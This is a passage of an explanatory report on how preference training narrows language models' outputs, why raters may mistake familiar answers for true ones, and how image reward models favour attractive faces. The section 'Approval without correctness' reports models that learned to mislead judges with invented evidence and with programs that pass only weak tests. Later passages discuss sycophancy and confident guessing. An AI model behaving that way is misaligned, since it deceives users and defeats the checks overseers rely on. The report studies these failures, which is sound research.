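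In the task with 1s and 2s, many of the MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the right format. GX-Chen and colleagues also compared MARA with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, on open-ended chat requests, using Qwen3-1.7B and a learned reward model. MARA's answers received higher scores from a reward model not used in training, 1.45 or 1.60 depending on the direction of the KL penalty, compared with 1.32 and 1.28 for the other two. They also used a wider range of word sequences. But variety in meaning, by one measure, fell from 0.22 before training to 0.19 for all the trained models, including those trained with MARA.

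Even if MARA succeeded completely, that would not show what originally caused the collapse. MARA gives all good answers the same basic reward, which removes the effects of raters' typicality bias, small differences in quality and errors in the reward model all at once. It then adds a bonus for rare answers, which would also counteract the advantage that common answers have during training. Equal probabilities are not always desirable either. If a user asks for a typical surname, or for a sample that reflects a real population, giving every acceptable answer the same chance is also inaccurate.

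### What collapse can show about raters

When a model collapses onto a few answers, something has favoured them, but the outputs alone don't show whether raters preferred typical answers. In the example with three answers, the probabilities changed from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. At β = 0.1, a typicality weight of 0.4 would produce this change if the answers were equally good. Unbiased raters would also produce it if they thought the most common answer was better than the other two by 0.20 and 0.37 on the reward scale. In both cases, about 55% of raters would choose the most common answer over the second most common. The preference pairs would look the same too, so separating the explanations requires an independent measure of quality.

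Typicality bias predicts that, among equally good answers, training will settle on the one most likely under the base model. If a model instead settles on an answer the base model rarely gave, that is evidence for some other cause, such as a difference in quality or an error in the reward model. But settling on the most likely answer does not confirm typicality bias, because most of the runs with 1s and 2s did the same without any raters.

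A typicality bonus could also come from the base model that the reward model was built on. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models can favour the writing style of their base model. A language model built on the same base model may then earn higher rewards regardless of the quality of its answers.

A model can give varied answers even if its raters were biased, because a high β, long answers or an early end to training could each keep the bias from having much effect. To find out what raters contributed, researchers need to measure rewards for answers independently matched for quality, or retrain the same model with only the preference data changed.

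## Loss of variety in trained language models

Tuned language models usually give less varied answers than their base models. Preference training causes some of this loss, but supervised fine-tuning often causes more. The remaining answers are sometimes atypical. For example, several models repeatedly produce character names that human authors hardly ever use.

### How researchers measure variety

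Researchers usually measure variety by sending a model the same request many times and comparing the answers. Measures of wording count how many different words and phrases the answers contain. Measures of meaning use a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar content get similar numbers, and calculate the average distance between the lists. The two kinds of measure can give different results, because sixteen stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper might share few phrases and still have the same plot.

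Another measure of variety is the effective number of answers, which is how many equally common answers would produce the same amount of repetition. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* calculates it as 1 divided by the chance that two answers match. If a model gives three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, two of its answers match 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), so the effective number is about 2.6. If training changes the shares to 92%, 7% and 1%, the effective number falls to about 1.2, although the model can still give all three. A related measure, the Vendi score, suits long texts that never match exactly. For 16 answers, it ranges from 1, if they all mean the same thing, to 16, if they have nothing in common.

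A base model can score well for variety of meaning by giving off-topic answers. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore consider only valid answers, and divide the effective number of valid answers a model gives by the number that exist. If a model asked for a random US state named only California and Texas, equally often, it would score 2/50, or 4%.

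### One base model, three kinds of training

In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of models' summaries, by several measures of wording and meaning. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Kirk's team found no meaningful difference in variety when models followed general instructions. Later studies attributed the loss to different stages of training, but they also used different models and data.

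*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows one base model along three lines of training. The model is the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage.

- The Think line learns to reason at length before answering. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
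- The Instruct line answers directly. It starts from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, then has more fine-tuning on answers from a wider range of sources.
- The RL-Zero line skips these steps and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

After supervised fine-tuning, the Think and Instruct model lines go through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training without a separate reward model. Both finish with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

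Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each request across 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, mathematics, story-writing and questions about contested values. The table gives the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
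| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models, though variety of wording often held steady or rose. In the Think line, stories became more varied in wording (from 0.23 to 0.80) but less varied in meaning (from 0.54 to 0.20).

The Instruct line lost 38 points overall. The model it started from had already lost 62, and fine-tuning on broader data restored about two-fifths of that loss. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that two similar teachers write similar answers, and that a model trained to imitate them becomes equally narrow. That is plausible, but the Instruct data also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning.

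The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct line, DPO reduced variety by 63 points on a test of predicting a program's output. For stories, it reduced variety by only 9 points, after supervised fine-tuning had reduced it by 49. On school mathematics problems, DPO increased variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning, which involved no raters, then reduced it by 37.

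The result for stories is the most relevant to typicality bias, because many different stories can be equally good, so raters' tastes can matter more. In both lines, most of the loss of variety in stories came before the developers used any preference pairs.

Even the losses of variety during DPO are weak evidence about human raters. Both lines used Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's and labels the stronger model's as preferred. The Instruct line also used pairs judged by a GPT model.

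Supervised fine-tuning might also pass on the effects of earlier preference training. DeepSeek-R1 had been through preference training, and so had GPT-4, one of the sources for the Instruct line. A model that imitates their answers may pick up any narrowness that training produced, so variety can disappear during fine-tuning even when earlier preference training is the cause.

The 93% for RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning does not always destroy variety, but the RL-Zero models also improved much less. They solved 50–61% of the school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, chose RL-Zero's stories over the base model's about half the time, and the Think and Instruct models' stories 97% of the time.

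Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to see whether reasoning was restricting their answers. In their results, variety in summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, although they conclude that variety was restored on no task. The summaries also became worse, so some of the added variety may be mistakes. On most other tasks variety stayed low, which suggests that the narrowing is mainly a lasting result of training.

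Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more varied if the training data are varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, four small tuned models answered questions from three large opinion surveys, each time as a member of a particular demographic group. At first, the effective number of answers from three of the models was typically between a third and two-thirds of the number from real members of the group. After training on roughly 3,000 real answers, all four models were typically within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer answers could reduce variety, and one model lost more than half of its variety before recovering. The training data were multiple-choice answers from thousands of people, whereas the Think line was trained on long answers by two chatbots.

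### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Some of the variety lost in training is harmless to lose because it consisted of mistakes. Suppose a base model solves a problem correctly in 8 of 16 attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the other 8. A tuned model that is right all 16 times will look less varied, even if it uses just as many methods.

Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety of meaning on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all answers and among correct answers only. If variety falls among the correct answers too, training has narrowed the range of good answers as well as removing mistakes. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

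| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
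| Completing functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues give lower shares in their discussion: 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The gap is largest for MBPP, where the published averages for the Think model also imply about 65%. On four of the six tasks, more than half of the narrowing affected correct answers too, by either calculation.

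The HumanEval comparison is weak evidence that training mostly removed mistakes. The base model solved only 14% of the problems even with 16 attempts, so its correct answers come from a small and probably easy set.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked how many different good outputs a user would get from a batch. They adapted 108 programming-contest problems so that each described the input but let the model decide what to do with it. They counted a program as good if it ran without errors and returned a result, and two programs as different if their results differed on the same inputs. For stories, GPT-4.1-mini judged quality and similarity.

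Preference-tuned models often looked less varied than models with only supervised fine-tuning on measures that ignored quality, but they produced more distinct good outputs, in both code and stories. In code, Shypula and colleagues found that the good programs from preference-tuned models were less varied among themselves, but there were many more of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run and all 20 do different things. A tuned model also writes 100, of which 80 run, but these do only 40 different things. The user gets twice as many distinct working programs from the tuned model, even though its working programs repeat one another more.

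The number of distinct good ideas matters to someone who wants a batch of them, but repetition among the good outputs is more relevant to typicality bias. For stories, the result also depends on GPT-4.1-mini's standard of quality, which might itself favour typical stories.

### Variation between people and between models

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), Murthy, Ullman and Hu compared variation in models' answers with variation among people. One task asked for the colour that goes best with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person answered twice, and the two answers tended to be closer to each other than to other people's, which suggests that individuals have different associations. Another task asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The researchers simulated individuals by giving the models short personal descriptions,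 such as an age, home town and job, or by making the models' word choice more random.

None of the ten models varied as people do, and the five tuned on preferences generally varied less than their counterparts. However, four of those five had learned from preferences supplied by other models. The fifth, Llama 2 Chat, had learned from people's preferences, but Murthy and colleagues compared it with its base model, so the comparison also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning.

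Different models can also resemble one another. Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Liwei Jiang and colleagues found similar answers both when one model answered repeatedly and when different models answered the same request. The similarity between models could come from raters everywhere liking the same typical answers, from shared web text, or from training models on one another's outputs.

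### Elara, Elias and the lighthouse

Character names can be compared with the names in birth registers and novels to check whether models narrow towards what is common among people. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. When the request gave no instructions about names, a model's most common name went to just over a fifth of its named characters on average. Two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name about 7.3% of the time, as often as if the model had chosen equally among about 14 names.

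The most common names in the English stories were ones such as Elara and Elias. A model that moved towards the most frequent names in the population would have used names such as James and Mary. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in the birth register. In French, Leo was the most common name in both, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births.

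Birth registers are an imperfect comparison, because novelists may also avoid ordinary names. Hamilton and Mimno compared AI stories with fiction in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026). They gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute short requests such as "Write a story", and collected 20,000 stories. Just over half featured a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including Elias, Mara, Elara, "keeper" and "clockmaker". The table shows how often some of these words appeared per million words. The last two columns cover fiction in the data used to train Olmo 3.

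| Word | AI stories | Novels, 2007–2021 | Base model's training data | Later tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

These words are therefore rare in human fiction, and even in the tuning data they are far less common than in the models' stories. Of the roughly 79,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno found in Olmo 3's tuning data, 3.8% contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

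The increase at DPO may not be due to preferences. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair, so their figures don't show whether preferred stories contained more lighthouses than rejected ones. The later data may include more text by models that already wrote about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation. Many stories in the tuning data involve copyrighted characters or adult content, and if training steers models away from both, an old man in a lighthouse may be among the safer subjects left.

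Other requests also produce both familiar and unusual default answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that 59% of the stories in a dataset written by GPT-4 begin with the conventional opening "Once upon a time". But when asked for a random city in the world, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso, which is neither Chile's capital nor its largest city.

The defaults also differ between companies and change between releases. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked 20 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to invent experts and other characters. When asked for a single expert, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of its replies, and Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds. The most common GPT default, Elara Voss, reached 23%. Elena Vasquez had fallen to 6% by Claude Sonnet 4.6. These percentages are rough, since each version answered only 30 requests of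 each kind. Brzozowski and Chung believe that Anthropic deliberately suppressed Elena Vasquez, although a change in training data could also have caused the drop.

Models from different companies favour different names. This suggests that, at least for invented experts, a model's own data and training matter more than a shared human taste, which should lead models to similar names. The differences fit better with Zhang and colleagues' account, in which raters' bias strengthens outputs that were already likely in a particular base model.

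A rare subject can still be typical in the strict sense, by combining common features as a composite face does. A gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper may combine features that many literary stories share, even if few authors write about lighthouses. "Elara" resembles several ordinary names, such as Clara, Lara and Elena. Word counts cannot rule out this kind of typicality, but they are evidence against the simpler idea that tuned models move towards whatever is most common in human writing.

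A name that is rare across the web can still be likely in a particular context. A base model might assign "Elara" a high probability in a chatbot's reply to a story request, especially if the model's training data included text by earlier chatbots. A direct test would measure the name's probability in that context in the base model, then again after each stage of training.

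## Judged truth and actual accuracy

Typical answers to factual questions are often correct, so a model that gives more of them does not necessarily become less accurate. The argument's last step requires raters to mistake familiar, easily read answers for true ones often enough to outweigh their preference for correct answers. Psychologists have good evidence that claims seem truer when they are easier to process. Raters of AI text also miss factual errors, but studies link this mainly to a confident tone and to raters' lack of time or information, not to typicality.

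### How ease makes a claim seem true

In 1977, Hasher and colleagues asked students to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some were true (lithium is the lightest metal) and some were false (the capybara is the largest marsupial). Students saw certain statements in every session and rated these as truer each time, whether or not they were true. The usual explanation for this illusory truth effect is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take the ease as a sign of truth.

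In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, which would exaggerate the effect. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raises a statement's rated truth by 0.37 standard deviations (g = 0.37). The estimates were 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, which did not differ reliably. For news headlines, the effect was only 0.17.

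The effect almost vanished, at 0.10, when people had to judge a statement's truth the first time they saw it. Warnings and time limits at the later test made no reliable difference. Raters have often seen a chatbot's claims before in ordinary life, without being asked to judge whether they were true, so telling them to watch for errors may come too late to remove the effect.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people obscure trivia statements up to 27 times. A week later, the participants rated how true those statements and some new ones were, on a scale from 1 to 6.

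| Earlier viewings | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The first viewing added more to a claim's judged truth than the next eight combined, and viewings after the ninth added almost nothing. If the same pattern holds outside the laboratory, a claim a reader has seen a hundred times will seem barely truer than one seen ten times, but both will seem truer than a new one.

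Repetition even makes claims that people reject seem truer. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024), Americans who accepted climate science rated sceptical claims about half a point truer on a six-point scale if they had seen them once before. Their beliefs had a larger effect, since they rated new claims that agreed with climate science 0.70 to 0.85 points above new sceptical ones.

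Legible print can have a similar effect. *Processing of veracity cues* describes how Reber and Schwarz printed statements in black or yellow on a white background. Regardless of whether the statements were true, people judged the yellow ones true about as often as chance and the black ones more often than chance. Later work has been less consistent, and *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports mixed results for changes in visual contrast. Raters usually see both answers in the same font, so these experiments are relevant mainly because they suggest that ease of processing can affect judged truth without any memory of the statement.

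The evidence on familiar wording is less direct. One theory holds that a statement seems true when it connects ideas already linked in memory, such as "student" and "teacher". In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, repeating a claim in different words increased belief in it at least as much as repeating it exactly, although few studies tested this. Familiarity with the idea seems to matter more than familiarity with the phrase. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality by a base model's probability for an answer, which depends on both the idea and its wording.

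*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that most of these experiments do not test whether the effect is specific to truth. Repetition might raise ratings of any kind, including liking. Either effect would help a familiar answer win a comparison, but only a truth-specific effect would mean that raters were mistaken about the facts.

### When ease is a good guide

Hassan and Barber used only true statements, so repetition made their participants' ratings more accurate. Reber and Unkelbach used similar reasoning in 2010 to defend treating ease as a cue to truth. If most statements people encounter are true, a statement that feels easy to process because they have encountered it before is probably true too.

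Suppose there are 500 true and 500 false statements about a subject, and someone calls a statement true only if it is familiar. The table compares a subject this person has learned about from reliable sources with one full of popular myths.

| | Reliable sources | Popular myths |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar true statements | 300 | 150 |
| Familiar false statements | 100 | 250 |
| Share of familiar statements that are true | 75% | 37.5% |
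| Correct judgements out of 1,000 | 700 | 400 |

With reliable sources, the person is right about the 300 familiar truths and the 400 unfamiliar falsehoods, which is much better than guessing, but they would do worse than guessing on popular myths. One such myth is that people use only 10% of their brains. Hassan and Barber report that nearly half of teachers surveyed in Britain and the Netherlands believed it.

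In this example, the rule beats guessing whenever more than half of the familiar statements are true. Ye and colleagues found an effect of the same size whatever share of an experiment's statements was true, which suggests that people follow the rule without checking that condition. But people can unlearn the habit. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the effect reversed after participants learned to associate ease with falsehood.

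Language models also weaken the cue by writing true and false statements equally smoothly. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that readers still trust fluent text as though it had taken effort and expertise to produce. In its experiment, readers gave fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a gap that chance could easily explain. Smooth wording therefore did not help them tell the two apart. But if both answers in a preference pair are equally smooth, only the familiarity of the claims could favour the false one, not ease of reading.

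### Factual errors that raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested whether raters notice factual errors and whether errors affect their ratings. One group of paid online workers marked errors of ten kinds in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

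The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, and checked a sample of the outputs themselves. The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for authoritative text. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious text than in ordinary outputs, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers reported more.

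Technical language did not mislead the workers in the same way. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex outputs, while the workers' estimates hardly changed, so polished writing does not always hide mistakes. Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), but this could partly be because better answers sound more assertive.

These experiments used models from 2023. A small fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. It examined 50 conversations that users had rated and found factual claims in only 12 of the responses. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had chosen the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning the model and caught it inventing facts.

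The sample is far too small to give a reliable error rate, but some of the errors were of the kind the argument about typicality predicts. They were "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources repeat. A rater who has seen such a figure before has a reason to believe it, and a model trained on the same sources may repeat it.

Citations give another test of whether raters check what they read. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on chatbots that can search the web, users seemed to reward the appearance of evidence, since irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

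Votes on questions about scientific literature show the opposite pattern. In *SciArena* (2025), supporting citations helped an answer and irrelevant ones hurt it. Longer answers also had less of an advantage than on Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer citations in total and marked an answer down when the citations in its text did not match its reference list. People who ask about research probably know more about the subject or check more carefully, so a feature that misleads other raters can inform them.

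### Confident, plain and hedged answers

An answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Nouakchott" can be correct and also accurately convey the model's uncertainty. If raters dislike the hedge, training could teach the model to sound sure when it is not.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this dislike of hedging in four preference datasets. In paired comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. But they also chose plain text 9% more often than text with expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". The raters were therefore biased against hedging rather than in favour of confidence.

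A preference for typical wording among raters could produce the same pattern. Both kinds of expression appeared in only about 3% and 5% of the texts, so plain statements were typical. A rater who just liked confidence should have preferred "I'm 100% certain". However, raters may have found both expressions unhelpful, and the answers differed in other ways, so a preference for typical wording is only a possible explanation.

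Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model trained on these datasets and found a much stronger bias. On average, the model gave plain statements a score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain statements and hedges predicts that raters would choose the plain statement more than 99% of the time. The test used only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", so complete answers may score differently.

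People using a chatbot treat a plain statement much like a claim of certainty. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw only the beginning of an assistant's answer to a difficult trivia question and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. When the answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

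*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that users who trusted a chatbot more reached the correct answer more often when the chatbot was right, and less often when it was wrong.

Recent reward models still penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* tested five models, four of them close to the best available at the time, on questions with known answers. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the direct one higher. A reward model can reasonably score a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one, but it should not score a direct wrong answer above either of those.

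The habit also appears in what models write. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64% compared with 40%). When a question left out a detail needed to answer it, the models stated an assumption or noted the gap in only 5.7% of the answers they attempted. These figures describe finished models, so they don't measure how much of the problem came from raters.

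### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training raises approval more than correctness. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. People judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

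| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. When people judged story answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The trained models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

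In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the story experiment. The training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward a convincing argument but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

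They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full stories and used a newer language model that could read them. The newer model also reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, it learned little, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text.

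Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters often cannot read a long source before judging an answer. That is true of some rating work, but it limits the finding to such work. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judgements, and they only partly examined the programming task, where the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Together, the two studies suggest that training can target approval instead of correctness when neither the rater nor the reward model can check the answer. When they have enough information to check it, the same kind of training can make a model more accurate.

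Neither study measured typicality. An invented quotation that supports a wrong answer may be persuasive without being at all typical.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even when the user is wrong. A sycophantic answer depends on who is asking, while a typical answer is the same for everyone. Suppose most people who ask about the brain expect to hear that humans use only 10% of it, and a base model also assigns that answer the highest probability. A sycophantic model would repeat the myth to a user who believes it but agree with a user who says it is false, whereas a model with only a typicality bias would repeat the myth to both.

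*One Bias After Another* measured sycophancy in reward models by adding a suggested answer to the user's message. It included only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. The five models favoured the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases when it was wrong and in 60% to nearly 100% when it was right. Since only the user's suggestion changed, a general preference for typical answers cannot explain why the models switched answers.

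Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour agreeable answers about as much as people do, so this bias may come from raters more directly than the preference for jargon and vagueness does. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, one user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. Such a vote reflects disagreement with the facts, regardless of the answer's style.

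It is also hard to stop a reward model from favouring agreement with users, because users are often right. An adjustment that made the models less likely to agree with mistaken users also affected their agreement with correct ones. Ease of processing presents a similar problem, because it is a useful sign of truth in some settings and misleading in others.

Length also needs to be separated from typicality, because reward models can be biased towards long or short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, the oldest reward model favoured padded answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. An error caused by either bias could look like a preference for typical answers if the typical answer happened to be the length the model favoured.

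### Familiar answers that are false

The most useful test would use questions whose familiar answer is wrong, such as "What is the capital of Tanzania?" The capital is Dodoma, but Dar es Salaam is the largest city and much better known abroad. A rater who chooses Dar es Salaam might prefer the familiar name or might believe it is the capital. Giving raters the correct answer beforehand would separate the two explanations, because any who still chose Dar es Salaam should be doing so out of a preference for the familiar name.

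No published experiment seems to have asked people to rate AI answers while varying typicality and correctness independently. Such an experiment would need both true and false versions of familiar and unfamiliar answers, all equally long and confident, with no hint of the user's opinion. Zhou and colleagues came close to part of this design with a trivia game in which the assistant's wrong answers named the largest city that was not the capital. In one version, people relied on confident wrong answers 73% of the time, but the game had no obscure wrong answers for comparison.

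*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions and varied the popularity of the wrong options, but it did not test raters. When the wrong options were popular, about 29% of the models' errors were on questions that the same model answered correctly when the popularity was reversed. In those cases, the models could find the correct answer, but the popular options led them to choose a wrong one. The study does not show that preference training caused this, since a model could learn the same tendency by predicting text in which popular names appear more often.

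InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 on TruthfulQA is evidence that training on human approval doesn't favour the typical over the accurate, because the test's questions invite common misconceptions. Demonstrations may explain part of the gain, but if approval training strongly favoured familiar falsehoods, InstructGPT should have done worse than GPT-3 on these questions.

Reward models can also detect errors in familiar-sounding text. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored answers to a question about the capital of Italy and gave "Rome" the highest score. Adding the correct nickname "The Eternal City" lowered the score slightly, and adding "The City of Love", a familiar phrase that refers to Paris, also lowered it. This is one easy question, but it illustrates why the typical answer does not always score highest. Its typicality bonus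 has to make up for any shortfall in quality.

### Rewards for correct answers

Much of recent models' training uses checkable rewards, which give no credit for a familiar falsehood. This should weaken the link between raters' mistakes and a model's accuracy, at least on the kinds of questions a program can check. But the check has to be thorough, and the two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment were not.

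Correctness rewards can also encourage confident guessing even when no human raters are involved. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) explains that if "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, a guess can only help. Suppose a model correctly estimates that the familiar answer has a 60% chance of being right and an unfamiliar one has a 40% chance. It scores highest by always giving the familiar answer with no sign of doubt, although that answer will be wrong in 40% of such cases.

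The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, for each wrong answer and give 0 for "I don't know". A model should then answer only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, so the model in the example should answer "I don't know". Its expected reward from guessing would be 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. For a medical diagnosis, the paper suggests a penalty of 100, which raises the threshold to about 99%.

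## Image models trained on human preferences

Programs can rarely mark a generated picture right or wrong, so developers of image generators rely heavily on people's choices. The effects are clearest in pictures of people. Reward models trained on those choices tend to give attractive faces higher scores, and generators tuned to raise the scores produce faces that are more attractive, younger and more often female. This is a shift towards an ideal, which may or may not be closer to the average. Reward models also tend to favour pictures of men in mostly male jobs and women in mostly female ones, which looks more like stereotyping. It is less clear how far raters are responsible, because image generators are already skewed before preference training.

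### How raters' choices become scores

Several research groups have collected people's choices between AI-generated pictures and trained reward models on those choices. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the origins of three widely used reward models.

| Reward model | Collection | What the raters did |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | Web users typed a request and clicked the picture they preferred |
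| ImageReward | ImageRewardDB | Annotators scored pictures for match to the request, technical quality and harmlessness, then ranked them |
| HPSv2.0 | HPDv2 | Annotators ranked pictures by quality and match to the request, with quality taking priority |

HPS is short for Human Preference Score. The later versions, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, used different data, and HPSv3's included real photographs.

Two other scoring models are useful for comparison because neither was trained on preference pairs. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and it scores how well a picture fits a request. The LAION aesthetic predictor scores a picture's looks without seeing the request. PickScore and the HPSv2 models are versions of CLIP trained further on human choices, so any bias they have that CLIP lacks probably comes from that further training.

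Developers use these scores to filter training data, rank generators and improve pictures. The simplest way to improve pictures is selection, in which the generator draws several for each request and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Fine-tuning changes the generator so that high-scoring pictures become more likely.

A third method, noise optimisation, leaves the generator unchanged. An image generator turns random noise, like the static on an untuned television, into a picture, and different noise gives a different picture for the same request. Noise optimisation calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change, and repeats this, often dozens of times.

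Preference training is common among image generators. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) checked the 18 downloadable models on a popular public leaderboard in August 2026. Ten were tuned on preferences, three were not, and the documentation for the other five did not make clear whether they were.

### Attractive faces

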